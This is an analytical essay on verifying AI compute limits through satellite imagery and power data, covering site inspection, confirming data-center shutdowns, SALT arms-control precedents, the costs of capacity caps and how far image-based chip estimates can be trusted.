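Images may give little warning when a company puts chips in an existing building, because there is no new foundation or steel frame to watch going up. Warning time is most useful when overseers are preparing for a general increase in computing, for example by hiring inspectors or planning power lines.

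### Choosing where to inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has its own satellite imagery team. It uses the images to evaluate what governments report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

At the Horinger campus, builders started clearing land for three zones at the same time, but only the western and southern zones later received the dense cooling typical of AI computing. An inspector with one day at the campus would have good reason to start with those two zones. A wrong choice would waste some time but would not lead to a false accusation, so weak evidence is acceptable for deciding where to inspect first.

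The IAEA can follow up on an image because governments have agreed to declare facilities and admit inspectors. No comparable international system exists for AI data centers, so for now overseers can respond to a suspicious image only by asking questions or doing more research. An inspector with access could count the chips and check their type, but Wasil and colleagues think detecting an unauthorized training run would probably also require chips that keep records of their activity.

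### Why a shutdown is easier to confirm than permitted use

If a developer keeps a promise to shut down a data center completely, the cooling fans and chillers stop and the site's power use falls almost to zero. A single clear sign of heavy cooling would therefore cast doubt on its compliance. If the developer instead promises to run only permitted work, the fans should run whether or not it keeps the promise.

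Analysts already use such signs to judge whether buildings are operating. At Horinger in March 2026, Epoch AI saw water vapor above some of the first building's cooling towers and concluded the building was probably still running. A second building had new towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI judged it was not yet at full capacity. By May, parked cars and colored smears from moving fans indicated that the second building was operating too.

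Suppose, using invented numbers, that a running data center shows moving fans or vapor in 80 percent of clear images, and a closed one never does. Five independent clear images of a running site would all lack both signs only about once in 3,000 tries, so five such images would favor a shutdown by about 3,000 to 1. The same images would provide no evidence about whether the site was doing permitted or forbidden work.

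Real images would be less independent than that. Cold air makes some fans unnecessary, and an operator who knew when satellites passed overhead could reduce the load for those few minutes. A power meter that runs all day avoids this problem, provided it also covers any generators on site.

The promise also has to define "shut down" strictly, because an idle H100 still draws about a seventh of its maximum power. If the rule allowed idling, the site's meter reading would be about the same whether all the chips were idle or a seventh were working at full power and the rest were off. Requiring the chips to be disconnected from power removes this ambiguity.

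A quiet building still does not prove that its chips are out of use, because the operator could have moved them. It also reveals little about the developer's other sites, which may have taken over the work. To confirm from outside that a company had stopped all training, an overseer would need to know every site it used and have all of them shut down. A shutdown is easy to confirm because it stops permitted work as well. An overseer could not have confirmed OpenAI's September pause this way, because ChatGPT stayed online.

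### The precedent of counting missile launchers

Nuclear arms negotiators once made a similar trade, limiting what outsiders could count instead of what governments most feared. In the 1972 Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Most were underground silos, which were large and slow to build, and satellites could see them during construction.

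Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each relied on its own satellites and other sensors, known as *national technical means*, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal launchers. Wasil and colleagues apply the same term to AI. They suggest that a future agreement could copy the non-interference commitments of START, a later series of nuclear treaties, and they think limits on data centers' computing capacity could plausibly be verified.

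The nuclear precedent also shows that a limit on visible objects can fail to limit an arsenal. A satellite could count silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries replaced single-warhead missiles with ones that carried several, so their arsenals grew while the limit on silos stayed in force.

Replacing the chips in a data center can likewise raise its computing capacity without changing its cooling or power supply. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, addressed the warhead problem with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them.

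An AI agreement could similarly treat each data center as if it held the most efficient chips available. Horinger would then count as about 201,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. China would have reason to object, but also to let inspectors confirm that the chips were older. Later nuclear treaties that limited warheads added on-site inspections.

The analogy between data centers and missile silos is weakest in how they are used. A silo has one purpose, so limiting silos restricted little besides military power. Limiting data centers would also restrict medical research, translation and everything else people do with AI chips.

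### What a capacity limit would cost

Most AI computing probably does not go to frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A general limit on AI computing would therefore mostly affect other work. To limit only the leading developers, governments would first have to know which sites those developers use, and outside observation provides only weak evidence of that.

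Even a capacity limit on one developer would restrict far more than its final training runs, because such a run needs only a small part of the company's computing. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A rule would have to limit the company to about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.2 percent of that total, to make a training run of 10^26 FLOP impossible within 180 days. The limit could be about 325,000 if the rule had to prevent only runs above 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the largest known run as of July 2026, but OpenAI would still lose four fifths of its capacity.

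These figures assume perfect utilization. At 40 percent, the higher limit would rise to about 812,000, just under half of OpenAI's total. The rule would then provide less certainty but leave more of the harmless computing unrestricted.

A looser limit would let the developer decide what to cut. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 75,000 for R&D, including 7,500 for its final training run. If a rule halved its total computing, the company could keep that run at its original size and cut experiments or service to users instead. Its need for revenue would discourage it from cutting service too far, but the limit would not require it to protect harmless uses first.

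Some American politicians already favor capping a country's total AI computing capacity. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, proposed limiting China to 10 percent of American capacity, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. His proposal would also account for the chips' memory and network connections. But ChinaTalk is confident in its own estimate of China's computing only to within an order of magnitude, which is too uncertain to show whether China was at 5 percent or 20 percent.

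Capacity limits have an advantage over limits on training runs, because outsiders can check a large site without seeing the developer's code or data. They are most attractive to governments that want to slow AI development as a whole and accept the loss of other uses of that computing capacity. They are poorly suited to stopping one dangerous project while leaving the rest of the industry alone.

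### How far to trust the images

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two consider the number of chips, their type and their power consumption difficult to determine from images. The Federation accepts that images cannot show chips indoors, but argues that images are valuable for verifying construction and visible equipment and for roughly estimating capacity.

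Later work supports the Federation on power. Its analyst inferred from the size of a new substation at Colossus 1 that the substation could supply about 150 megawatts, the same amount the local utility had announced. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, consistent with a published figure of 300. Both results concern capacity rather than consumption, and a known site with public utility records is an easy test. The Federation's analyst had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two groups are not fully independent.

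Heim and Pilz's skepticism still holds for chips. Horinger's chip count comes from sales data and an assumed occupancy rate. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI entry that based a count of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips partly on connected turbines and partly on Musk's earlier posts. That may be the best estimate available, but nobody can use it to check Musk's claims about the chips.

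Readers can easily mistake a capacity estimate in a database for a measurement. "81,000 H100-equivalents" looks as reliable as a count of cooling towers, but it depends on several assumptions that images cannot test. Overseers can reduce this risk by recording which parts of an estimate come from observation, which from the company and which from assumption.

A correct result can also create false confidence. Epoch AI was right to dispute Musk's gigawatt claim, but that does not make a similar image reliable evidence about training. Likewise, a government that verified the shutdown of every site on its list could conclude that a developer had stopped, while the work continued at a site the government did not know about.

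| Task | Support from capacity evidence | What else an overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check claims about construction or power capacity | Supported | Dated images and clear definitions |
| Enforce limits on outdoor equipment | Supported | The legal rule and, for some rules, operating records |
| Choose sites to inspect | Supported | A right to enter |
| Confirm that a known site has shut down | Supported if power or heat readings are available | Repeated readings and a strict definition |
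| Anticipate new capacity | Partly supported | Regular images and chip delivery dates |
| Compare countries' total computing | Partly supported | Chip sales, smuggling and cloud rental records |
| Enforce a limit on computing capacity | Partly supported | Chip types and a list of all relevant sites |
| Confirm that a site runs only permitted work | Unsupported | Records or measurements from inside |
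| Confirm that a developer has paused one model | Unsupported | Training records and staff accounts |
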